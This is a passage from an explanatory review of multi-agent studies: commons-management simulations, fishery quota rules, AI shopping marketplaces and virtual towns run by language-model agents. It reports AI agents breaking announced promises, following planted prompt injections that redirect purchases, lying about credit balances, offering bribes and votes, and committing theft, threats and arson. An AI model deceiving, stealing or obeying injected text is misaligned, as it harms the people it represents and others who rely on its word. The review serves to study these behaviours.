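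In the column for surviving lakes, a run counts only if at least one agent was still active at the end. Each figure comes from five runs, so small differences are not meaningful, but some newer models clearly still fail to solve the problem. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents without laws overfished in every round and lasted fewer than three rounds on average. Groups of Mistral Large 3 agents never overfished, but on average fewer than two of the five agents were left at the end, because the others had starved even though the lake was healthy. Under GovSim's original survival rate, these runs would have counted as complete successes.

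Across all the models, laws raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference isn't statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons Rehm made. When he shrank the lake until it could no longer feed five agents, laws hardly helped. Agents often proposed removing a member, but almost always voted against it when the ballot named the member to be removed. In a separate test, voters approved the same removal law 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later. It is hard to say what these agents would do in general, because so much depends on how the software presents a choice.

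### Predictions and promises

Agents that can't talk to each other have to guess what the others will do, and guessing more carefully can make things worse. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without discussion on Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small model. Groups lasted an average of 5.6 rounds out of 12 on the lake, 2.6 on the pasture and 1.4 on the river. When each agent also had to predict the others' next moves and respond to them, groups lasted 7.6 rounds on the lake but only 2.3 on the pasture. Agents that tried to infer the others' intentions did worse than those that predicted nothing, lasting only 3.5 rounds on the lake.

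Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Their own method is to instruct each agent to work out from the shared situation how the whole group should divide the work or the resource. With these instructions, the groups lasted 11.9 rounds on the lake, 8.6 on the pasture and 10.1 on the river. But like the universalisation sentence, the instructions contain much of the answer. One of the three possible cases they list is a resource where one agent's use leaves less for the rest, and in that case they tell the agents to divide it into separate shares.

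Talking is only useful if agents keep their word. In a three-agent fishing game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing and then took 5 fish, reasoning that the total catch would still be safe. In another case, it announced a catch of 2 and took none, to avoid a collapse of the fish stock. GovSim makes it easier to hold agents to their promises by showing everyone's catch before the next discussion, but real fishers can hide some of their catch.

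### People in the same dilemma

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can sustain shared resources through their own rules, monitoring and norms. GovSim reproduces one part of this, that talking helps, but its agents had no formal way to fine or exclude anyone. Koster and colleagues' pool game showed that people don't automatically succeed either, though its players couldn't talk.

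Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, offers a more direct comparison, based on a laboratory game that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with 280 people. Four players own a pool of $120, and each can take up to $30 of it in steps of $3. A player's payoff is

(what she takes)/3 + (what everyone leaves)/4

A player who takes $3 receives $1 but cuts every player's share of the remainder by 75 cents. She gains 25 cents overall, while the group loses $2. Each player earns $30 if nobody takes anything and $10 if everyone takes the maximum.

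In one version, three players choose first, and the fourth, called the king, may then take everything that remains. Cox, Ostrom and Walker found that adding a king broke down the cooperation that people sustained under equal rules. Borah had language-model agents play a repeated version in which the remaining pool doubles after each round and the agents can't talk. Under equal rules, five of the six models in his main comparison preserved the pool for twelve rounds in every run, but only GPT-4o did so with a king. Groups of GPT-5 agents never failed under equal rules but lasted fewer than four rounds on average with a king.

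The models therefore changed in the same direction as people did. The size of the change is harder to compare, because the people played once and the models played up to twelve rounds. Borah reports that GPT-4o's kings behaved most like human kings, while smaller models took three to four times as much as people. His results also suggest that arithmetic isn't the only obstacle, because GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions but emptied the pool almost immediately when the group had a king. Models may also recognise games like this from their training data, whereas most people in a laboratory won't recognise them.

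### Learning to set a quota

A manager that controls the whole catch doesn't need to predict what each fisher will do, but it still has to learn how the fish stock behaves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), from the ecologist Carl Boettiger's group, trains a neural network to set yearly quotas in a simulated fishery. The network takes the stock size as input and aims for the largest total catch over time, with later catches counting for less. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes the same kind of manager and notes that its quota can range from zero to almost twice the carrying capacity. Only its training, then, keeps it from ordering the fleet to catch every fish.

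Boettiger's group chose this problem because the best policy can be calculated exactly and compared with the network's. We can work out that policy for the logistic stock if we ignore the costs of fishing. One more ton left in the water adds r(1 − 2N/K) tons to next year's growth. The manager should leave fish in the water until this gain falls to the interest rate, the return that the money from selling that ton would earn in a bank. With r = 0.4, K = 100 and interest of 5%, the fleet should leave a stock of 43.75 and catch whatever grows above it, about 9.8 a year.

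Under this policy, the stock survives the mistake that destroyed it in the first example. If r is really 0.3, the fleet still stops fishing at 43.75 and catches about 7.4 a year instead of 9.8.

The calculation also shows a problem with the goal of maximising discounted catch. If the interest rate is at least r, the best policy under this goal is to catch every fish at once and bank the money. For a slow-growing species with r = 0.05, interest of 5% is enough. A network trained on this goal could learn to wipe out such a species because the reward its designers chose favours doing so.

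Training a network is more useful when no exact solution is available. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) simulates fish of different ages and gives the manager only imperfect measurements of the total stock and the average weight of a fish. Average weight could help because a stock of many young fish will develop differently from a stock of a few old fish with the same total weight. These networks all learned on simulated fish, so we can't judge from their scores whether the model of the stock was right.

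### Testing a rule against several possible seas

Fisheries scientists deal with this uncertainty through a method called management strategy evaluation. They build a set of simulated fisheries that differ in whatever the scientists don't know, such as how fast the fish breed or how many boats cheat. In each one, they also simulate the yearly survey, including its errors. They apply a candidate rule to the survey results, let the simulated fleet catch what the rule allows, and repeat this over simulated decades. They look for a rule that works acceptably across the whole set, even if another would do better in their favourite model.

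We can run a small version of this test with the logistic stock. Suppose the stock starts at 50 with K = 100, and we don't know whether r is 0.4 or 0.3, or whether the survey is accurate or always overcounts the fish by 50%. The table shows the yearly catch that each rule eventually produces.

| Possible sea | Always catch 10 | Catch 20% of the reported stock | Catch 10% of the reported stock |
|---|---|---|---|
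| r = 0.4, accurate survey | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| r = 0.3, accurate survey | Stock gone in year 13 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| r = 0.4, survey too high | 10 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| r = 0.3, survey too high | Stock gone in year 13 | Stock dwindles towards zero | 7.5 |

Anyone sure that the top row describes the real sea would choose one of the first two rules. The last rule catches a quarter less in that row, but it is the only one that preserves the stock in every row. The test covers only the listed seas, though, and even the last rule would fail if the true r were 0.1.

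### Southern bluefin tuna

The southern bluefin tuna stock was down to 5% of its historical size in 2010, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025). The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) has used a rule of this kind since 2012, one of the first for any tuna. The rule is a formula that calculates a total catch limit from survey and fishing data, and the member countries agree to it in advance. Its record is evidence for testing rules in simulation, but not for putting a learning program in charge, because the formula isn't a trained network.

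In 2026 CCSBT scientists estimated that the stock's capacity to reproduce had recovered to 28% of its original level, with a plausible range of 21% to 37%. Their 2023 estimate was 23%, with a range of 21% to 29%. These ranges overlap, so the rise since 2023 is uncertain, but the recovery since 2010 is too large for estimation error to explain. Fishing pressure is now about 55% of the level that would give the maximum sustainable yield.

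We can't be sure how much of the recovery is due to the rule, because there is no second southern bluefin stock, managed without it, for comparison. The fish may simply have bred well. The simulations also predicted a slower recovery. The commission had tuned the rule to give the stock at least an even chance of passing 30% of its original level by 2035, and CCSBT projections now suggest that this will happen by 2028. The simulations may have been too pessimistic. The fleet has also caught less than its yearly limit, reporting 18,891 of the 20,647 tonnes allowed in 2025.

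The original rule relied on aerial counts of young fish. When those surveys ended, scientists had to change the rule, and in 2019 the commission adopted a replacement that uses other data. The commission also has a procedure for detecting when the real fishery leaves the range that the simulations covered and deciding how to respond. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, calls such cases "exceptional circumstances."

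Exceptional circumstances arose in 2026 because boats had caught more fish for their effort in 2025 than the tests allowed for. The scientists judged the risk to the stock to be low and left their advice unchanged. The commission then raised the limit for 2027–2029 to 23,647 tonnes a year, the largest increase the rule permits. The scientists' judgement is plausible given the other signs of recovery, but catch rates can mislead because fleets are good at finding the places where fish still gather.

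The rule also has to work when fishers don't fully obey it, so the simulated fisheries for the current version include CCSBT estimates of plausible illegal and unreported catches. Some overfishing is openly known. Indonesia exceeded its allowance by about 457 tonnes in 2019 and 2020 combined, and CCSBT (2025) reports that it is compensating for the excess in instalments through 2026. The formula sets only the total catch, so the countries still have to negotiate how to divide it.

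## Markets of shopping and selling agents

A formula represented the customers in the simulated markets where pricing programs learned to keep prices high. By late 2025, companies offered agents that shop, such as OpenAI's Operator, and agents that help merchants deal with customers, such as Meta's Business AI. If both kinds become common, agents will negotiate many purchases with each other.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a market before it exists, with language-model agents as both buyers and sellers. The work came from Microsoft Research, with a collaborator at Arizona State University. Only the customers' wishes are invented. The agents are the systems under test, so it doesn't matter much whether they behave like people.

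### From request to payment

Customers want either a meal from a Mexican restaurant or work from a contractor. Each order has one to three items plus one or two other requirements, such as outdoor seating or live music. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses. There are about three businesses for each order, and only some of them can satisfy the order completely.

A customer's agent first searches for businesses and gets back their names and descriptions. It then messages some of them to ask about prices and amenities. Each business has its own agent, which has access to the menu but not the customer's budget. The business agent can answer in text or send a formal proposal listing items and prices. The customer's agent completes the purchase by paying for a proposal.

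Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as

utility = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, with outdoor seating, so V is $22. If her agent pays $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating, she gains $12. If it pays $9 at one without, she loses $9, because the meal then counts for nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum over all purchases.

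This rule is easy to apply but harsh. Most people would still get some value from eating the right meal indoors, so the scores overstate how much a missed detail matters.

### A good shortlist and a long one

In the easy version of the search, each agent started with the three businesses that best matched the order. In the realistic version, it wrote its own queries and got pages of ten results based on menu items.

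The researchers compared the agents with simple rules that used only part of the information. One rule picked a random business with the right menu, and another picked the cheapest business with the right menu without checking amenities. Even with realistic search, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet all beat both rules, so they evidently got useful information from their conversations.

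With the ideal shortlist, the best models came close to the maximum possible welfare. Bansal and colleagues name GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the closest. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a web summary of the same study, names GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the two Sonnets, so the exact ranking doesn't mean much. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market. Qwen3-14B did badly everywhere, sometimes stopping before it paid and sometimes buying far too much.

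The agents did worse when the search returned more results. The table shows approximate welfare in the restaurant market, where the maximum was about 2,200.

| Model | 3 search results | 100 search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

(Microsoft's text puts GPT-5's second figure at 1,400, but the 44% fall in the paper matches the 1,100 in Microsoft's chart.)

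Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent over a hundred messages per customer and still did worse than when it had only three search results. Only about three businesses were designed around each order, so most of a list of a hundred had to be irrelevant, and Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting more unsuitable businesses also brings in more poor early proposals, which the agents tend to accept. They didn't test this explanation separately.

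### Fake awards and planted instructions

In another experiment, some businesses put dishonest text in their descriptions. They claimed fake awards, invented happy customers, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or used prompt injection, disguising text as system instructions that told the agent to choose them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected by manipulation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the most aggressive prompt injection. Prompt injection could divert every payment by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to the dishonest business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews. The results for GPT-4.1 are unclear because the paper lists it among the resistant models, while a chart caption in Microsoft's summary describes it as much more vulnerable than Gemini.

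Counting payments shows whether a trick works but not how strong it is. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured strength by adding a promotional sentence to one of two matched products, then raising that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. Six of the promotional conditions won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. So a sentence that wins nearly every sale at equal prices may only break ties, or it may outweigh a price increase of about a fifth. Some of these sentences, such as a claim that 10,000 customers chose the product, would be useful information if true, so responding to them isn't always a mistake.

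### The first offer wins

The best-known result of Magentic Marketplace is that agents usually accept the first proposal they receive. Bansal and colleagues summarise it as a 10 to 30 times advantage for response speed over quality. Microsoft gives these rates for five of the models:

| Model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
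| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The ratio compares how often agents chose the first proposal with how often they chose the third, not fast sellers with good ones. It can also be below 10. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

If the first of three offers is r times as likely to win as each of the others, it wins r/(r + 2) of the time. That is 83% when r is 10 and 94% when r is 30, compared with 33% when the agent has no bias. For a given r, the first offer wins less often when there are more offers. With ten offers and an r of 10, it would win 53% of the time.

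Every rate in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only 15 choices. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had chosen the third proposal one more time, its ratio would have dropped from 14 to 6.5. The direction of the bias is clear because every model that bought anything showed it, but its size is very uncertain.

It is also unclear how much the bias harms customers, because Bansal and colleagues don't report how often an agent accepted the first offer when a better one came later. If the three offers were equally good, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly reached maximum welfare with an ideal shortlist of three, so accepting early probably did its customers little harm there. It would do more harm in a market where prices or quality vary widely.

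### Newer models and the order of a list

An agent that sees three offers together only has to compare them, but an agent with only one offer must decide whether to wait for more. Bansal and colleagues found that this difference affects agents' choices. When search results listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among them.

Other shopping tests have found a stronger effect of listing order. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites the ACES benchmark, in which agents running on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. Buecheler and colleagues also found that agents chose the first option too often.

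Among newer models, or at least the better ones, list position probably affects choices more when the options are equivalent than when they differ. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between pairs of New York hotels and showed each pair in both orders. Five small models chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time whatever it offered. The choices of the other 23, including GPT-5.4 and its mini and nano versions, depended at least partly on what the hotels offered, though one of the 23 still chose the first hotel about 81% of the time. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which focuses on GPT-5.4 mini and nano, had agents choose software tools. When the listings were identical, the first tool's share of choices was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's, although Claude favoured the second.

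None of these studies repeats the first-proposal test, so it is unknown whether newer models still accept the first offer they receive. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) comes closest. In its simulated markets, the first offer anchored later ones, even those from agents on the opposite side that could have opened at any price. An early offer can therefore influence agents that keep bargaining instead of accepting it.

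### A race to answer first

If shopping agents do take the first offer, sellers have a strong reason to respond quickly. Suppose three restaurants sell the same meal to 1,000 customers and earn $5 per sale, and the first offer is ten times as likely to be accepted as either of the others. The fastest restaurant gets about 833 orders and earns roughly $4,170, while the other two get about 83 orders and earn roughly $420 each. A slow restaurant could gain by spending up to $3,750 to become the fastest, but it would gain little from a better menu or a lower price, because most agents would never consider its offer. If all three bought equally fast systems, they would again split the orders evenly and gain nothing from the spending.

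Bansal and colleagues predict this kind of arms race but didn't observe one. Their market was static, so businesses couldn't learn from lost orders or pay for faster responses. A real marketplace could also change its rules to hold all proposals for a minute and deliver them together, so that the agent chooses from a list. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this, but their listing results suggest it would help with the better models.

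The prediction also assumes that sellers notice what wins orders and adjust. People who run businesses probably will, but another simulation gives some reason to doubt that language-model agents would do so on their own.

### A town that hardly changed its prices

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 language-model agents live and work in a simulated copy of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The town has 762 registered places, most of them with priced menus. Agents can work shifts, buy food and pay each other, and those who own a business can set its prices and wages. Unlike some other virtual towns, it has no government. The simulation records where every rupee goes.

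They compared runs in which an average of 0.5 tourists arrived per hour with runs in which 6 arrived per hour. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks.

| Outcome | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

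The extra tourists brought in a lot of money, but almost none of it reached workers, whose wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed the prices of only about 0.3% of menu items, whether business was good or bad.

Households didn't pass money on either. The researchers gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of the typical agent's wealth. Thirteen simulated days later, those agents still held 96.7% of it. Regmi and colleagues compare this with people, who typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, but thirteen days is a short time in which to spend one.

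Agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in a run of about 28,000 actions, but Regmi and colleagues don't conclude that the agents were irrational. The town's design already made prices sticky, and nobody reminded owners that they could raise wages when business was good. The researchers acknowledge that such a reminder might change the result. The simulation therefore can't show that language models are unable to run a responsive business, but it does show that agents given control over prices won't necessarily use it, as sellers in a market need to.

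Short simulations can also mislead. The correlation between the agents' wealth ranking at the start and after two weeks was 0.96. It fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and to 0.75 after 26, although only one run lasted that long. Changing the language model from Qwen3.8-27B to GPT-OSS-20B affected every outcome the researchers compared and cut median wealth by 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but with only six matched pairs of runs, the test could easily have missed one.

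### Handing in a list instead of haggling

A market can also reduce the advantage of speed by replacing negotiation with a matching mechanism, a procedure that takes everyone's preferences and computes who gets what. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer company X to company Y as an employer, and X prefers Ben to Ana. If Ana applies first and X accepts her at once, Ben ends up at Y. Economists call this outcome unstable because Ben and X would both rather be matched with each other.

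Deferred acceptance, a standard mechanism, avoids this. Each applicant applies to their favourite company. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until the rejections stop. Company X would keep Ana only until Ben applied, so it wouldn't matter which of them applied first.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five matching mechanisms with free negotiation. Five agents on one side had to pair up with five on the other, as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. The researchers used GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran each combination of model, story and preferences 100 times. In the negotiations, either the researchers paired agents at random each round or applicants chose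 whom to talk to.

With deferred acceptance, at least 86% of outcomes were stable in every setting, compared with at most 60% with random pairing. When applicants chose their partners, fewer than 70% of outcomes were stable in most settings, but nearly all were stable in three. This suggests that negotiation can work when preferences are easy to reconcile.

Hoshino and colleagues also measured how often outcomes were efficient, meaning that no applicant could do better without another doing worse. Under a lottery that lets applicants choose in random order, at least 99% of outcomes were efficient, compared with at most 46% under random pairing. But the lottery doesn't take the companies' preferences into account. Another mechanism, top trading cycles, lets applicants in effect swap places at which they have priority. It should also be efficient when everyone reports their preferences honestly,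 but in some of the job-market settings fewer than 50% of its outcomes were.

The agents submitted their true preferences much more often than people had in comparable experiments. People did so 45% to 55% of the time under deferred acceptance, even though lying can't help them there. But the agents had an easy task, because the researchers gave each one a complete ranking, which it only had to copy. A real shopping agent first has to find out what its user wants.

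### Sixty-nine people and a duplicate snowboard

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace in December 2025 in which AI agents did all the buying and selling of real belongings for 69 employees. The company's model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted items and haggled on Slack without checking with the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

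Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, though only one led to real exchanges. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then its most powerful model, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. The median price was $12, and for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

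People barely noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who used each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If neither model were preferred overall, a split at least this uneven would still happen about a third of the time.

So the choice of model matters with real goods too, as it did in Magentic Marketplace and the simulated town. These average price differences come from four versions of the trial. Only one led to real exchanges, but all four used real items and the owners' real wishes. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and had little reason to cheat each other, so the trial provides almost no evidence about resistance to fake reviews or planted instructions. We also can't tell whether the agents struggled with having more than 500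 items listed, because nobody knows what the best set of trades would have been.

The trial didn't test first-offer bias either, because the software chose at random which agent acted next, so no agent could win by answering faster. The agents did haggle. One Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and let several interested buyers bid the price up to $65 instead of accepting the first offer. The agents had more trouble with what the interviews had left out, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

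## Virtual towns populated by language-model agents

The agents in the simulated Lakeside had jobs and money but no government. In other virtual towns, agents can also pass laws, expel each other, steal, and set fire to buildings. Developers build these towns to learn how agents behave when they share a place for days or weeks without a fixed task.

### Smallville and Project Sid

Park and colleagues at Stanford created the best-known early example, Smallville, in 2023. Its 25 residents were invented characters, whereas researchers later modelled agents on real people they had interviewed. Each resident stored what it saw and did as memories, scored by importance. From time to time it reflected on these memories, drew more general conclusions and stored those too. It used both the memories and the conclusions to plan what to do next. A resident that had chatted with a neighbour about music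 several times might conclude that the neighbour loved music, then invite him to a concert.

Over a few simulated days, the residents formed relationships and held a party. The Stanford team judged them by how believable they seemed, which is a sensible standard for characters in a game. But believability is weak evidence of how people, or AI agents with real work to do, would behave.

Project Sid, from the company Altera, followed in 2024 with agents in the video game Minecraft. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, describes runs in which 30 agents shared a village for 20 minutes, all with the same instruction to survive and help build it. The researchers identified 15 roles from the agents' goals and actions, including farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith.

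When the researchers then removed the component that let agents work out what others were trying to do, agents struggled to keep to one role and their work became more alike. This is better evidence than believability because it compares villages with and without one component, and it suggests that agents specialised partly by watching each other. Scouts and strategists appeared when the village's goal was military defence, and curators and collectors appeared when it was art and culture. This result is less impressive because a language model that reads about defence in its instructions might choose to be a scout whatever its neighbours are doing.

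### Ten agents and a supply of energy

Smallville and Project Sid each used a single company's models. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) is a study from Emergence AI, a start-up that develops AI for businesses. It compared five towns that differed only in the underlying model. Four towns each ran on a different model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Each town started with ten agents and ran for up to 15 days.

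A town has more than 40 locations, New York's weather, and access to live news and the internet. Its agents choose from more than 120 tools, including ones for sending a message, writing a blog post or hugging someone. Some tools work only in certain places, so an agent has to go to the library to do research. The agents' instructions identify them as AI systems and name the model they run on, so the town tests the AI systems themselves rather than using them as stand-ins for people.

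Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. An agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who vote on which agent deserves a grant. It can also ask other agents for credits or steal theirs.

Any agent can propose a law, a new tool, a new resident or the removal of a resident. A proposal passes if 70% of the agents support it, which in a town of ten means the proposer and six others. An administrator program then carries out the proposal, and removals are permanent.

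### Five outcomes

Akkil and colleagues counted punches, thefts and arson as crimes, and left out failed attempts. They also checked suspected lies against the towns' records.

| Town | Agents left at the end | Crimes | Voting | Verified lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, with much more dissent | 12 |
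| Grok | 0, within about 4 days | 183 | Few proposals | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | No votes | 0 |

The crime figures come from *Emergence World*, a blog post by Emergence AI on the same experiment. Angelo (2026) brought them to a wider audience in a Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, which reported the crimes and deaths but not the lies.

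The Gemini town had about as much crime per day as the Grok town, roughly 46 incidents, yet all its agents survived, so crime alone probably does not explain the Grok town's collapse. As a share of all actions, crime was slightly higher in the Gemini town (5.3%) than in the Grok town (4.6%). An agent can leave a town only by running out of energy or by losing a vote. One Grok agent told the others it was dying but never used its roughly 15 credits to recharge. Agents in the GPT-5-mini town died because they neglected to keep themselves going, and at least some of the deaths in the Grok town may have had the same cause.

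Agents in the Claude town passed a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable, and by the end they had added 32 articles to the constitution. It's less clear what these laws achieved. Agents in the five towns could also write new tools for everyone to use, but they registered only two in total and used them nine times. The instructions had warned agents not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues classify 98% approval as a rubber stamp, though they add that the high turnout suggests real engagement.

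### The honest town and the peaceful one

To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five towns. They then compared each suspected lie with the logs and the record of every credit transfer. In a typical lie from the Claude town, an agent that still had credits told several others that it had none left and would shut down unless they sent one.

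| Town | Suspected lies | Impossible to check | Not lies | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Mixed | 28 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| Gemini | 16 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Grok | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The other 11 in the Claude town were part of two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see whether others would believe them. Akkil and colleagues did not decide whether those 11 should count.

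The Claude town's 18 verified lies don't necessarily make it the least honest. A lie told to five agents counts as five, and all 29 suspected lies in that town came from about six episodes. The Claude town also ran much longer than the Grok town, and both averaged about one verified lie a day. Claude agents mostly lied about their credit balance, which is easy to check, whereas agents in the Gemini and mixed towns also made claims such as having rewritten the ledger, which left no trace in the records. If all the uncheckable claims in the mixed town were false, it could have had as many as 21 lies. The model that looked for lies was also a Gemini model, so it might have been more lenient with the Gemini town's agents.

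A statement counted as a verified lie may still have been a mistake, because the records can show that it was false but not that the agent knew it was. Two seconds after a transfer failed, one agent in the mixed town announced that it had sent the credit. In a separate check, Akkil and colleagues counted a claim about a nonexistent agent called Lux as misinformation. But the town hall had marked a proposal to create Lux as implemented, and two residents had published a welcome letter, so an agent that mentioned Lux may have believed that Lux existed.

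Still, the repeated false claims about credits are hard to explain as mistakes, and they show that an agent can follow the rules on violence and theft while misleading its neighbours for gain. One possible reason is that the rules clearly forbade violence and theft but not deception. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts, but the constitution and instructions they reproduce contain no rule against it, and the warnings cover only violence, theft and arson. Running the Claude town again with an explicit ban on lying would be a simple way to test this explanation.

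Agents also proposed far more corrupt deals than they carried out, so counting suspicious messages alone would have greatly overstated the corruption. The Grok agents alone offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two traded votes and no completed bribes. One of the two trades involved no money, and in the other the recipient returned the credits.

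### Do safe agents turn bad in mixed company?

The best-known claim from the experiment is that a safe agent can become unsafe through contact with other agents. Emergence AI's post describes Claude agents as peaceful on their own but prone to intimidation and theft when placed with other models. It suggests they learned bad norms from their peers, which Akkil and colleagues call normative drift.

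In the mixed town, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on GPT-5-mini and two on Claude. The table shows violations as a share of each model's actions.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

The two Claude agents committed 3 violations in 8,168 actions. One of them, a risk researcher called Kade, committed all three in a single episode on the tenth day. After a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the public library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole its credits twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none in about 4,000 actions.

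Kade offers the cleanest comparison because it had the same role and model in the Claude town, where it took 1,826 actions without a violation. At its mixed-town rate, we would expect 1.3 violations in that many actions, and if violations were independent, there would be none about a quarter of the time. The evidence is even weaker because the three violations happened in one quarrel, which makes them closer to one event than to three.

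Nobody in the Claude town burned down Kade's home, so its good behaviour there doesn't show how it would have responded to an arsonist. Kade may have had the same tendency to retaliate in both towns but had reason to act on it in only one. It targeted only the agent that had attacked it, whereas we might expect it to start robbing or attacking others too if it had picked up its neighbours' norms. The platform can simulate a malicious agent, so Akkil and colleagues could put a scripted arsonist in an otherwise all-Claude town. If Kade also retaliated there, its behaviour could be explained without bad norms among its peers.

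On lying, however, the Claude agents behaved better in the mixed town. They told none of the 12 verified lies there, while the Claude town had 18.

The largest change was a drop in violations by the three Grok agents, who committed 10 in the mixed town but would have committed about 105 at the Grok town's rate. Unlike Kade's thefts, this difference is too large to dismiss as chance. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the restraining influence of a mostly law-abiding population, but elsewhere they describe the Claude agents in the same town as surrounded by a high-violation majority. The first description fits the figures better, because Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations (91%).

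The Grok agents may have improved because fights died out sooner, even if no agent adopted a new norm. Violence in the Grok town spread through retaliation. In the first recorded clash, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, which immediately punched back. The mixed town had fewer Grok agents to hit back. Blackbox still ran on Grok there, but Anchor ran on Gemini.

The agents' roles may also have mattered. All five towns had the same ten roles, some of which encouraged trouble. The conflict mediator had instructions to use physical confrontations to create real stakes, and the resource strategist's instructions suggested destabilising rivals. In the mixed town, Gemini agents held both of these roles. The 4.6% for the Grok town covers all ten roles, while the 0.4% for the mixed town covers only three, so a fair comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.

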